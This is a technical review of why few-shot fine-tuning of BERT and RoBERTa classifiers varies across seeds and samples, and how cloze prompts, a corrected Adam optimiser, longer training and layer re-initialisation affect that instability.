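# Few-shot fine-tuning of masked language models: why results vary and generalise poorly, and what cloze prompts change

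## How a masked language model is fine-tuned on few labels, with and without a prompt

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The best-known examples are BERT, which Google published in 2018, and RoBERTa, a retrained version that Facebook published in 2019. People use such models mostly to classify text, for example to decide whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. To build a classifier, they take a model that has already been trained to predict hidden words (pretraining) and train it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

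Fine-tuning works well with many thousands of labels but is erratic with a few dozen. Two runs on the same examples can give very different results if only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, differs. Using a different few dozen examples can also change the result, and the classifiers often do poorly on text unlike their training examples. Since 2020, researchers have also been able to start from the same model and labels but word the task as a fill-in-the-blank question, called a prompt. This usually raises accuracy and often narrows the spread between runs.

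### Pretraining on hidden words

To train BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) split text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and picked 15% of them at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In their example, the picked word is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". The model has to predict "hairy", usually from "my dog is [MASK]", but occasionally from "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.

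The encoder, the main part of the network, turns each token into a vector that reflects the whole surrounding text. In the large versions of both models, this vector is a list of 1,024 numbers. The model then scores every word in the vocabulary by comparing the vector at the chosen position with a stored vector for that word. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training raises the probability of the original word at that position.

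The random and unchanged tokens are meant to reduce a mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning, which would arise if the model were pre-trained only on masked text, because the input in ordinary fine-tuning contains no mask symbol. When fine-tuning uses a prompt with a blank, the input does contain the mask symbol.

BERT also puts a special marker, CLS, in front of every input. In classification tasks, the encoder's vector for this marker, h_CLS, serves as a summary of the whole input. During pretraining, BERT received pairs of text passages, half of which were consecutive, and used h_CLS to predict whether the second passage followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that h_CLS is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning.

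RoBERTa's pretraining does even less to prepare the summary vector, h_CLS, for later tasks. Liu, Ott and colleagues, in *RoBERTa* (2019), kept the hidden-word objective, drew a fresh set of masks each time the model saw a text, and dropped the next-sentence objective. Scores on later tasks stayed level or rose slightly without that objective, but those tasks have tens of thousands of labels or more, which is enough to train h_CLS for a new task. It is unclear whether the same holds with 32 labels, and much of the few-shot work uses RoBERTa.

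### One review, two classifiers

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020), Gao, Fisch and Chen illustrate both methods with the film review "No reason to watch it," which the model must label positive or negative.

In head-based fine-tuning, the practitioner adds a new output layer, the classifier head, on top of the encoder. The head is a table of weights W with one row per class. Each row has as many numbers as h_CLS, so a two-class task on RoBERTa-large needs 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new weights. The class probabilities are softmax(W h_CLS), or written out for a class y with row w_y:

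p(y | x) = exp(w_y · h_CLS) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h_CLS)

Here x is the review and k runs over the classes. Pretraining does not supply W, so researchers usually draw each of its weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, as Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) do in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. Before fine-tuning, chance therefore determines which class gets the higher score for "No reason to watch it."

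Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, summed over the labelled examples:

L = − Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i)

where y_i is the correct class of example i. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one half, that example adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.99 it adds 0.01. Each training step adjusts the head and the whole encoder together. In BERT-large that means 340 million weights, of which the head makes up 0.0006%, and repeated runs on fixed data show that even this sliver can swing the outcome.

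Prompt-based fine-tuning adds words instead of weights. A template turns the review into "No reason to watch it. It was ____." with the mask symbol at the blank, and two label words stand for the classes: "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The encoder produces a vector h_MASK at the blank. The model already has a vector u for every word in its vocabulary, since it needed them in pretraining, so the probability of the positive class is

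p(positive | x) = exp(u_great · h_MASK) / (exp(u_great · h_MASK) + exp(u_terrible · h_MASK))

and other tasks add one term for each further label word. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, and training still adjusts the whole model. But no weight starts from a random draw. The first guess is not random either: with no labelled examples at all, this template and these two words gave Gao and colleagues 83.6% accuracy on a standard set of film reviews.

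In both formulas, each class has a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector best matches the encoder's output. The prompt can be described as a head whose rows start out as the vectors for "great" and "terrible". This head uses the encoder's output at a different position, and the input has a few extra words. Switching from head to prompt therefore changes the starting weights, the position and the text at once, so a gain in accuracy alone does not show which change was responsible.

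For tasks with two sentences, the blank goes between them. A typical template is "first sentence? ____, second sentence", with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as label words. A space before a label word can matter, because RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "great" with and without one. Gao and colleagues use the entry with the space because that form occurs in running text. They also say the method is better suited to tasks with short inputs, few classes and a natural fill-in-the-blank wording.

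### Pattern-exploiting training

The name "cloze" goes back to a 1953 fill-in-the-blank procedure for measuring how readable a text is. The Gradient's explainer *Prompting* traces prompts for language models to the first GPT models, where researchers worded a task as text without changing the weights. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) combined cloze questions with fine-tuning for masked models and named the method pattern-exploiting training (PET). Later work calls their "pattern" a template, and their "verbalizer" is the mapping from classes to label words.

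PET involves more than fine-tuning with one prompt. Schick and Schütze assumed a practitioner with a few labelled examples, a lot of unlabelled text and no good way to tell which prompt is best. The procedure has three steps.

1. Write several patterns and fine-tune a separate model for each on the few labelled examples. For restaurant reviews on a five-star scale they used four, among them "It was ____." and "All in all, it was ____.", with "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" as the label words.
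2. Let all the models together label the unlabelled text. PET averages their class scores, by default giving more weight to patterns that did well on the training examples before any training, and keeps the resulting probabilities rather than a single hard label.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, with a head, on this much larger machine-labelled set.

The first step also includes a little of the original hidden-word task, to keep the model from forgetting its pretraining. The combined loss is L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_MLM, where L_CE is the cross-entropy on the labels, L_MLM is the hidden-word loss on unlabelled text, and α is 0.0001. The weight α is so small because L_MLM is typically much larger than L_CE.

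An iterative version, iPET, trains several generations of models to reduce the risk that weak patterns fill the final training set with wrong labels. Each model gets a new training set labelled by a random quarter of the other models, favouring examples on which they are confident. The sets grow fivefold per generation until they reach at least 1,000 examples.

PET thus ends with a head-based classifier, trained on the averaged output of many prompted models (twelve for the restaurant reviews, from three runs of each of the four patterns). On the English tasks, Schick and Schütze report standard deviations of at most 0.4 percentage points for PET. That is very little variation, but averaging many models reduces variation and the unlabelled text also helps, so the figures are poor evidence of how much a single prompted model's results vary.

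Gao and colleagues simplified the idea by using no unlabelled text and, in their main results, one template per model. They trained on 16 labelled examples per class and held out another 16 per class for validation, which they used to choose settings and a stopping point. Their package, LM-BFF, also includes an automatic search for templates and label words, and an option to append a solved example from each class to the input. Their prompt-based fine-tuning without these extras most closely matches head-based fine-tuning, so it makes the cleaner comparison.

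### Where the randomness comes in

Instability was on record from the beginning. Devlin and colleagues noticed that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several restarts and kept whichever model did best on the validation set. Each restart changed two things, the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. A full list for few-shot work is longer:

- The head's starting weights differ from seed to seed. Prompt-based fine-tuning has no new head and therefore lacks this source.
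- The order of the data varies. Training goes through the examples in small batches, and a shuffle decides which examples share a batch and which come last.
- Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each step, typically 10%.
- The labelled examples are themselves a draw. Somebody labelled these 32 reviews out of thousands and could have labelled others.
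- The validation set is a draw too. It has no direct effect on the weights, but it decides which settings and which stopping point win, and a set of 32 examples decides this noisily.

*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviews 415 papers and adds two more sources of variation: small changes in the wording of a prompt, and differences in software and hardware. It also notes that "random seed" often refers to both the head's starting weights and the data order. A study that reports results "over five seeds" may therefore have varied more or fewer things than a reader assumes.

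Distinguishing these sources of variation matters because they do not affect results equally. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) compares them while accounting for their interactions. The choice of labelled examples and the split of the data mattered for most models and datasets, whereas the effect of data order and starting weights on fine-tuning depended on the model and dataset.

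It helps to keep two kinds of spread apart. Seed variance is the spread when the labelled examples stay fixed and only the seed changes. Sampling variance is the spread when somebody draws a new set of examples. If an experiment redraws the examples and also changes the seed each time, the variance it measures is a sum:

total variance = average seed variance within a sample + variance of the sample averages

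One run per sample is not enough to separate the variation due to the choice of examples from the variation between runs on the same examples. Gao and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over five redrawn pairs of training and validation sets, choosing the settings again for each pair. Their figures fairly represent what a practitioner with one set of labels faces, but they do not show how much of the spread would disappear if the examples stayed the same.

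### Two meanings of instability

Most studies measure instability by the spread of the final score. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, write the definition as

Var_A[Accuracy(f_A)]

where A is the fine-tuning procedure with all its random choices and f_A is the classifier that comes out of one run. Papers usually print the square root, the standard deviation. Mosbach and colleagues also define a failed run, following Dodge and colleagues: one whose accuracy at the end of training is no better than that of always guessing the most common class. A few failed runs among many good ones are enough to produce a huge standard deviation, so the same figure can describe a method that always wobbles a little or one that usually works and sometimes collapses.

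Two runs with equal scores can also behave differently. Suppose two runs classify the same 100 reviews, and the first gets reviews 1 to 10 wrong while the second gets reviews 11 to 20 wrong. Both have 90% accuracy, so the variance of accuracy is zero, yet their answers differ on 20 reviews. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) gives an extreme example in which each of two models is right on exactly the half of the test data that the other gets wrong.

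Mosbach and colleagues mention an alternative that would catch this, which they call per-point stability. It swaps the order of averaging, taking the variance across runs for each example first and the mean over examples afterwards:

E_x,y ( Var_A ( 1[f_A(x) = y] ) )

The symbol 1[f_A(x) = y] equals 1 when the run classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise. If a fraction p of runs gets an example right, the example contributes p(1 − p), which is largest when the runs split evenly. Du and Nguyen use a closely related measure, pairwise disagreement, which is the share of test examples on which two runs' predictions differ, averaged over all pairs of runs. With two classes, two independent runs differ on an example with probability 2p(1 − p), so pairwise disagreement is on average twice the per-point measure.

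Disagreement is the stricter measure, since two runs cannot differ in accuracy by more than the share of examples on which they disagree. It is also more relevant to somebody retraining a deployed classifier, who cares how many individual decisions will flip. Du and Nguyen found that different measures of instability tend to diverge more as models become more stable. The standard deviation, the only such measure that most few-shot papers report, is therefore least informative about the methods that it rates as most stable.

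### Few-sample and few-shot studies

Much of the early evidence on instability comes from datasets that were small only by the standards of the time. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples and cut others down to 1,000. Mosbach and colleagues worked in the same range. Both studies concern few-sample fine-tuning, whereas few-shot fine-tuning uses a few dozen examples, typically 16 per class, or 32 for a two-class task.

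Results from one range may not hold in the other, perhaps because the training schedules differ. Dodge and colleagues trained BERT for three passes over the data. Gao and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with two to eight examples per step, which is about 60 to 250 passes over 32 examples, though the model selected on the validation set may come from earlier in the run. Zhang and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues both attribute few-sample instability partly to stopping training too early. That explanation is unlikely to apply unchanged to a run that has repeated every example a hundred times.

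The models and validation sets also differ. The few-sample studies mostly use BERT-large and validation sets of a hundred examples or more, while Gao and colleagues mostly use RoBERTa-large and, on two-class tasks, 32 validation examples. A remedy that works on 2,500 examples is reasonable to try on 32, but it needs a separate test at that size.

### The benchmark tasks

Seven English datasets recur in this literature. Five of them (SST-2, RTE, MRPC, CoLA and MNLI) belong to GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding datasets. The other two are SNLI and TREC. The templates, sizes and baselines below come from Gao and colleagues. In few-shot work, researchers use only a few dozen examples drawn from the full training set.

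| Task | What the classifier decides | Full training set | Template and label words | Score for always guessing the most common class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 6,920 | "sentence It was ____." great / terrible | 50.9 |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 2,490 | "first? ____, second" Yes / No | 52.7 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,668 | "first ____, second" Yes / No | 81.2 (F1) |
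| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | "sentence This is ____." correct / incorrect | 0.0 (Matthews correlation) |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, across many genres | 392,702 | "first? ____, second" Yes / No / Maybe | 32.7 |
| SNLI | The same three-way choice, on a different collection of sentence pairs | 549,367 | "first? ____, second" Yes / No / Maybe | 33.8 |
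| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer a question asks for, such as a person, a place or a number | 5,452 | "____: question" Human / Location / Number and three more | 18.8 |

Scores are accuracies in per cent unless the table gives another measure. F1 combines the share of true paraphrases that a classifier finds with the share of its "Yes" answers that are correct. Most MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "Yes" gives an F1 of 81.2, and a few-shot result in the seventies is worse than that. Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and is often multiplied by 100. SST-2 also comes in a larger GLUE version with about 67,000 training items, so some studies count it among the big datasets. Gao and colleagues test RTE on its validation set of only 277 examples, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point.

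## Experiments that keep the data fixed and vary the seed or the training recipe

The most direct way to measure seed variance is to fine-tune the same model on the same examples many times. Several groups did this around 2020, nearly always with BERT-large, a new classifier head and at least 1,000 labelled examples. By the end of 2020, two of these groups had traced most of the failed runs to the training recipe.

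### A grid of 2,100 runs

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on MRPC, RTE, CoLA and the larger version of SST-2. Every run used three passes over the data, 16 examples per step, and a peak learning rate (the number that scales each weight update) of 0.00002. One seed set the starting weights of the head and another set the order of the training examples. The researchers ran all 625 combinations of 25 head seeds and 25 order seeds on each of the three small tasks, and a 15 by 15 grid on SST-2.

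The grid shows how much of the spread remains when one of the two factors stays the same. The figures are standard deviations of validation scores, in points.

| Task | All runs | Runs that share a head | Runs that share a data order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRPC | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST-2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that head and order contribute about equally, but the table also shows that neither contributes much alone. Squaring the figures to get variances shows that on RTE, fixing the head removes only about 9% of the variance and fixing the order about 6%. Most of the variance comes from the particular combination of head and order, or from something else that differed between runs, possibly dropout. The grid can't separate these because it has only one run per combination.

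Some seeds were nevertheless better than others. Head seed 12 came first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2, which is hard to attribute to chance. Statistical tests also found a difference between the best and worst seeds on every task, although choosing the best and worst of 25 seeds before testing makes a difference easier to find.

On MRPC and RTE, the distribution of scores has two peaks, a high one from good classifiers and a low one from failed runs. With the worst seeds, a run is more likely to fail than to learn anything. The large standard deviations on the small tasks therefore mostly reflect how often runs fail. On SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples, the whole spread of scores is about a quarter of a point.

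Changing only the seed and keeping the best run can also make a model look much better. The best of the 625 RTE runs reached 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model, and the best MRPC run beat the published score of RoBERTa. These are validation scores, and Zhang and colleagues later found that choosing the best of too many runs lowers the expected score on separate test data, because the selection starts to overfit the validation set. They recommend five or ten runs.

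Because failed runs can usually be spotted early, Dodge and colleagues also suggest starting many runs and dropping the weak ones. For a computing budget equal to 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to train 41 runs for 30% of the full training and finish only the best 11.

### What happens in a failed run

Mosbach and colleagues looked at ten failed runs on RTE and found that the training loss stayed close to 0.69 throughout, no better than an even guess between the two classes. The models had not learned even their training examples, so overfitting does not explain their poor scores.

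Training updates each weight using its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. It computes gradients layer by layer from the output downwards, and if they shrink on the way, the lower layers receive almost no signal. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the gradients of one failed and one successful run on RTE. In the failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients, and those in the lower layers had practically vanished. In the successful run, the gradients also started small but began to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly a hundred times as large as in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, showed the same pattern.

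Du and Nguyen provide indirect support. They raised the learning rate until 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed, and compared the internal vectors that different runs produced for the same text. By two of their three measures, failed runs resembled each other more than successful runs did. That would follow if most of the weights in the failed runs had barely moved from the shared starting point.

Vanishing gradients describe a failed run well, but a plot of two runs doesn't show why the gradients vanished. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the optimiser or the length of training and counted how many runs still failed.

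### The missing correction in Adam

Almost everyone fine-tunes these models with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_t = β1 m_{t−1} + (1 − β1) g_t

v_t = β2 v_{t−1} + (1 − β2) g_t²

At step t the weight moves by α m_t / √v_t, where α is the learning rate. This formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, so m_t averages over roughly the last ten gradients and v_t over roughly the last thousand.

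Both averages start at zero, so early on they are too low. Writing out v_t as a sum over all past gradients gives

v_t = (1 − β2) (g_t² + β2 g_{t−1}² + … + β2^{t−1} g_1²)

If the squared gradients have had the same expected value from the beginning, the expected value of v_t is that value times (1 − β2)(1 + β2 + … + β2^{t−1}), which equals 1 − β2^t. By the same argument, m_t falls short by the factor 1 − β1^t. Kingma and Ba therefore divide each average by its shortfall, a step they call bias correction. The corrected update is

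α · √(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t) · m_t / √v_t

so the correction amounts to multiplying the learning rate by √(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t).

The version of Adam that Devlin and colleagues released with BERT leaves this out. Early in training v_t is much further below its proper value than m_t, and since v_t is in the denominator, the uncorrected steps are too large. They exceed the corrected ones by the inverse factor, (1 − β1^t) / √(1 − β2^t):

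| Step | 1 − β1^t | √(1 − β2^t) | Uncorrected step as a multiple of the corrected one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.100 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 1.3 |

The excess peaks at about 6.6 around step 12 and then fades slowly. Kingma and Ba had warned that when β2 is close to 1, leaving out the correction leads to very large steps and often to divergence.

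The standard BERT recipe guards against large early steps with warm-up. The learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak over the first 10% of the run, then falls back to zero. A shorter run has a shorter warm-up, but the period in which Adam's steps are too large stays the same length, so the warm-up in a short run ends while the steps are still several times too large. The next table applies the formula to the setting that Zhang and colleagues used, three passes over the data with 32 examples per step.

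| Training set | Total steps | Warm-up ends at step | Excess at the end of warm-up | Excess at the last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 examples | 96 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| RTE | 234 | 23 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| CoLA | 804 | 80 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| MNLI | 36,816 | 3,682 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

On RTE, the learning rate reaches its planned peak of 0.00002 while the uncorrected steps are still six times too large, so the effective peak is 0.00012. On MNLI, the planned rate at step 12 is only 0.3% of its peak, so multiplying it by 6.6 does no harm, and the error has almost disappeared by the time the rate peaks.

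Zhang and colleagues compared Adam with and without the correction, using 50 seeds for each version on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread across the four tasks and also lowered the average training loss. It made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, as the table would suggest. By the time of this study, many studies of BERT's instability had used the uncorrected version, which had spread to several widely used software libraries. One of them, Hugging Face's Transformers, made the corrected version its default in July 2019.

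The correction matters less for RoBERTa. Mosbach and colleagues found a smaller benefit there than for BERT and ALBERT, and the optimiser settings probably explain part of this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with β2 = 0.98, and at that value the formula never gives an excess above about 1.6. Since much of the few-shot work uses RoBERTa, the missing correction is a less likely culprit there. (Direct comparisons of prompts and heads show whether prompts keep their advantage once both use a repaired recipe.)

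Later work on Adam supports the view that bias correction matters only because it changes the learning rate. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, trained a language model with 160 million weights from scratch, with and without the correction. With warm-up and the best learning rate for each version, the results were the same, although the uncorrected version was more sensitive to the learning rate at the usual β1 and β2. They also point out that the correction makes the early steps larger when β1 = β2 = 0.95. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) likewise describes the correction as an automatic warm-up when it is applied to a variant of Adam that has no bias to correct.

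If so, fine-tuning BERT was unstable because its early steps were too large, and other ways of keeping them small should also work. Mosbach and colleagues report that a lower learning rate with longer training makes fine-tuning much more stable.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Before these diagnoses, a common explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. On this account, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can move the weights so far from their pretrained values that the model loses the knowledge stored in them. In *Mixout*, Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) proposed keeping the weights close to those values as a remedy.

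Their method is a variant of dropout. When dropout switches off a unit of the network, the effect is the same as setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero. Mixout instead puts those weights back to their pretrained values for that step, with a probability p for each unit. For a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), Lee and colleagues prove that the expected loss under Mixout is at least

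L(w) + (m p / (2(1 − p))) · ‖w − w_pre‖²

where w_pre stands for the pretrained weights and m depends on how steeply the bowl curves. Training with Mixout thus works like adding a penalty for moving away from w_pre, and the penalty grows with p. BERT's loss is not convex, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing that it works there.

Lee and colleagues tested Mixout on BERT-large with 20 restarts per task. On CoLA, seven runs ended at chance level with the standard recipe, but only one did with Mixout at p = 0.7, and the average score rose from 38.8 to 57.4. The average on RTE rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. On SST-2, which has plenty of data, combining Mixout with a direct penalty on distance from the pretrained weights made almost no difference.

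Mosbach and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation by measuring how well models from three failed and three successful runs on RTE could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at it, but replacing about 10 of their 24 layers with the original pretrained ones, starting from the output, was often enough to restore this ability. The successful models had also forgotten something in their top layers, though far less.

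This pattern is consistent with vanishing gradients. In a failed run, only the top layers receive large updates, so the other layers barely change. A failed run also never learns the new task, so it's hard to argue that learning it displaced the old skill. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed training causes the forgetting.

If that is right, Mixout should help less once the optimiser is fixed. Zhang and colleagues found this when they retested it with the corrected Adam. Plain fine-tuning averaged 90.8 on MRPC and 89.0 on STS-B, compared with 90.4 and 89.2 for Mixout. Directly penalising distance from the pretrained weights brought no noticeable gain either. They argue that such methods had partly been making up for the missing correction.

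Forgetting also doesn't easily explain one of Lee and colleagues' own results. When they applied Mixout to the new head as well, pulling it back towards its random starting weights, the RTE average rose again, from 61.6% to 66.5%. Random weights contain no knowledge to preserve, so Mixout seems to help at least partly by limiting how far the weights move.

Du and Nguyen reassessed the same methods in 2023 with ten runs each and the corrected optimiser. On RTE, two runs of BERT-large with Mixout disagreed on 15.4% of test examples on average, compared with 13.8% without it. On CoLA, Mixout reduced disagreement from 7.9% to 7.1%. They take these mixed results as a sign that forgetting may not be the actual or only cause of instability. However, they used p = 0.1, whereas Lee and colleagues had recommended 0.7 to 0.9 and had seen no benefit below 0.4. In the formula above, the penalty at p =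 0.1 is 21 times weaker than at p = 0.7. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about Mixout at the recommended strengths, and the case against forgetting as the cause of instability rests mainly on the 2020 experiments.

### More steps on the same examples

The other common explanation was that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable. But a smaller dataset also means a shorter training run, because the standard recipe uses three passes over the data whatever its size.

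Mosbach and colleagues separated the effect of having few examples from that of training for few steps. They drew 1,000 training examples each from CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds. With three passes over the examples, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, the spread across seeds returned almost to its original level, with one failed run on CoLA and none on MRPC or QNLI. Accuracy remained lower than with all the data.

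They repeated the experiment on SciTail, a dataset of science questions recast as entailment.

| Training data | Passes | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 23,596 examples | 3 | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples | 3 | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples | 71 | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Repeating the same 1,000 examples removed nearly all the instability and recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest would have required more examples.

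Mosbach and colleagues conclude that dataset size in itself is not the cause. They tested this with 1,000 examples, keeping the sample fixed while changing the seed. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure sampling variance, which is how much scores would change with a different 1,000 examples. It also doesn't establish that 32 examples behave like 1,000.

More steps also mean a longer warm-up. Three passes over 1,000 examples, at 16 per step, take 189 steps, about 19 of them warm-up. Seventy-one passes take nearly 4,500 steps, about 450 of them warm-up. Part of the benefit may come from gentler early training, which the experiment doesn't separate from the effect of more updates.

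Mosbach and colleagues recommend combining the two remedies. Their recipe uses Adam with the correction, the usual peak learning rate of 0.00002, and 20 passes over the data instead of three. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds on the validation sets.

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC (F1) | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, three passes, no correction | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
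| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
| Corrected Adam, 20 passes | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

On CoLA the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8, because runs stopped failing. On RTE it fell only from 4.5 to 2.7. The standard recipe's average on RTE was below the score for always guessing the most common class, so most of its runs must have failed, and failed runs have similar scores, which kept the standard deviation low. By standard deviation alone, the standard recipe would seem more stable on RTE than Mixout, which scored 14 points higher on average.

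The comparison is a little unfair to Mixout, because the averages it uses for Mixout match those that Lee and colleagues published for Mixout combined with the direct penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. On CoLA, more runs failed with that combination than with Mixout alone. Mixout alone averaged 57.4, which is still well below the repaired recipe's 62.1.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training for longer, from 200 to 3,200 steps, and used validation data to choose the number of steps. This helped most on datasets cut down to 1,000 examples. On MNLI, the average rose from 52.2% to 67.5% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 to 1.1. On the full CoLA dataset, longer training didn't improve the score once Adam had bias correction (62.4, against 63.0 without the longer training). The best number of steps varied by task, so they advise tuning it.

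### Starting the top layers afresh

Zhang and colleagues also questioned whether all of BERT's pretrained layers are worth keeping. Earlier studies suggested that the middle layers transfer best to new tasks, while the top layers specialise in predicting hidden words. So before fine-tuning, they gave new random weights to the top one to six layers and to the small layer that prepares the summary vector for the head.

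With the corrected Adam and three passes over the data, resetting the top layers raised the average score on every dataset tested and usually narrowed the spread. Test accuracy rose from 69.5 ± 2.5 to 72.6 ± 1.6 on RTE, and from 52.2 ± 4.2 to 66.4 ± 0.6 on 1,000 examples of MNLI. The training loss also fell faster. Training for longer without the reset closed much of the gap, though resetting still added about a point on MNLI. Resetting too many layers hurt performance, presumably because it discards general knowledge of language. In Du and Nguyen's reassessment, resetting the top layers was the only method that improved on ordinary fine-tuning by every measure.

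A prompt avoids the random weights of a new classification head, but that can't by itself explain why prompts might reduce instability, at least with 1,000 examples or more. The head has 2,048 random weights, whereas a single layer of BERT-large has more than 12 million. If random starting weights were harmful in themselves, resetting whole layers should have made results much worse, but it improved them.

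However, applying this remedy to prompts would be risky, because a prompt relies on the skill that the top layers specialise in, and resetting those layers would erase it.

### Successful runs still differ

Correcting the optimiser and training for longer prevents most failed runs, but the successful runs still differ in how well they generalise. Mosbach and colleagues trained BERT-large on RTE for 20 passes and compared ten successful runs. All of them fitted the training examples almost perfectly, yet their validation accuracies differed noticeably. Across 450 models with various settings, runs with nearly the same training loss also had quite different validation scores. Training until the loss fell as low as 0.00001 did no harm. They therefore divide the instability into an early optimisation problem, which they can largely fix, and later differences in generalisation, which remain.

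It is harder to tell whether some of these successful runs are really better than others. In Du and Nguyen's experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-large on RTE gave a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and two runs disagreed on 13.8% of the test examples, or about 19 of roughly 139. If the two runs were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be right wherever they disagreed, and their scores would typically differ by about √19, or 4.4 examples, which is 3.1 points. That corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2 points, slightly more than the 1.8 observed.

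This rough calculation treats the disagreements as independent, but it suggests that the remaining spread on RTE could come entirely from equally good classifiers making different mistakes on a small test set. If so, picking the run with the best score might bring no gain on new data. In either case, about one prediction in seven depends on the seed.

For this reason Du and Nguyen recommend using more than one measure. They compared the standard deviation with six other measures, three based on the models' predictions and three on their internal vectors. The prediction measures are pairwise disagreement, Fleiss' kappa (a standard index of agreement among several raters) and a measure of how far the predicted probabilities differ. On MRPC, Mixout had the smallest standard deviation of the five methods they compared (0.7 points) but the second-highest disagreement (8.8%). Du and Nguyen suggest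 starting with the standard deviation and adding finer measures when it is low.

### Seed variance in recent models

Failed runs did not disappear after 2020. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. On tasks with a lot of data the seed hardly mattered: the standard deviation was 0.07 points on QQP, a large set of question pairs. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE it was 18.2 points, around a mean of 69.6%. (Zhou and colleagues call this figure a variance, but their formula takes the square root.)

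Three runs at about 84.5% and two at 47.3% would produce those two RTE numbers, and 47.3% is the score for always guessing the less common class on RTE. So two of the five runs probably failed outright. Zhou and colleagues used a standard script from Hugging Face, whose library had made the corrected Adam its default years earlier. If they kept the default, the correction alone was not enough to prevent failed runs.

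They also tested whether any seed was consistently best. Many programmers use 42 by habit, and some believe it works better than others, but none of the five seeds consistently beat the rest. This doesn't support the idea that some seeds work well everywhere, though five are too few to rule out what Dodge and colleagues saw among 25.

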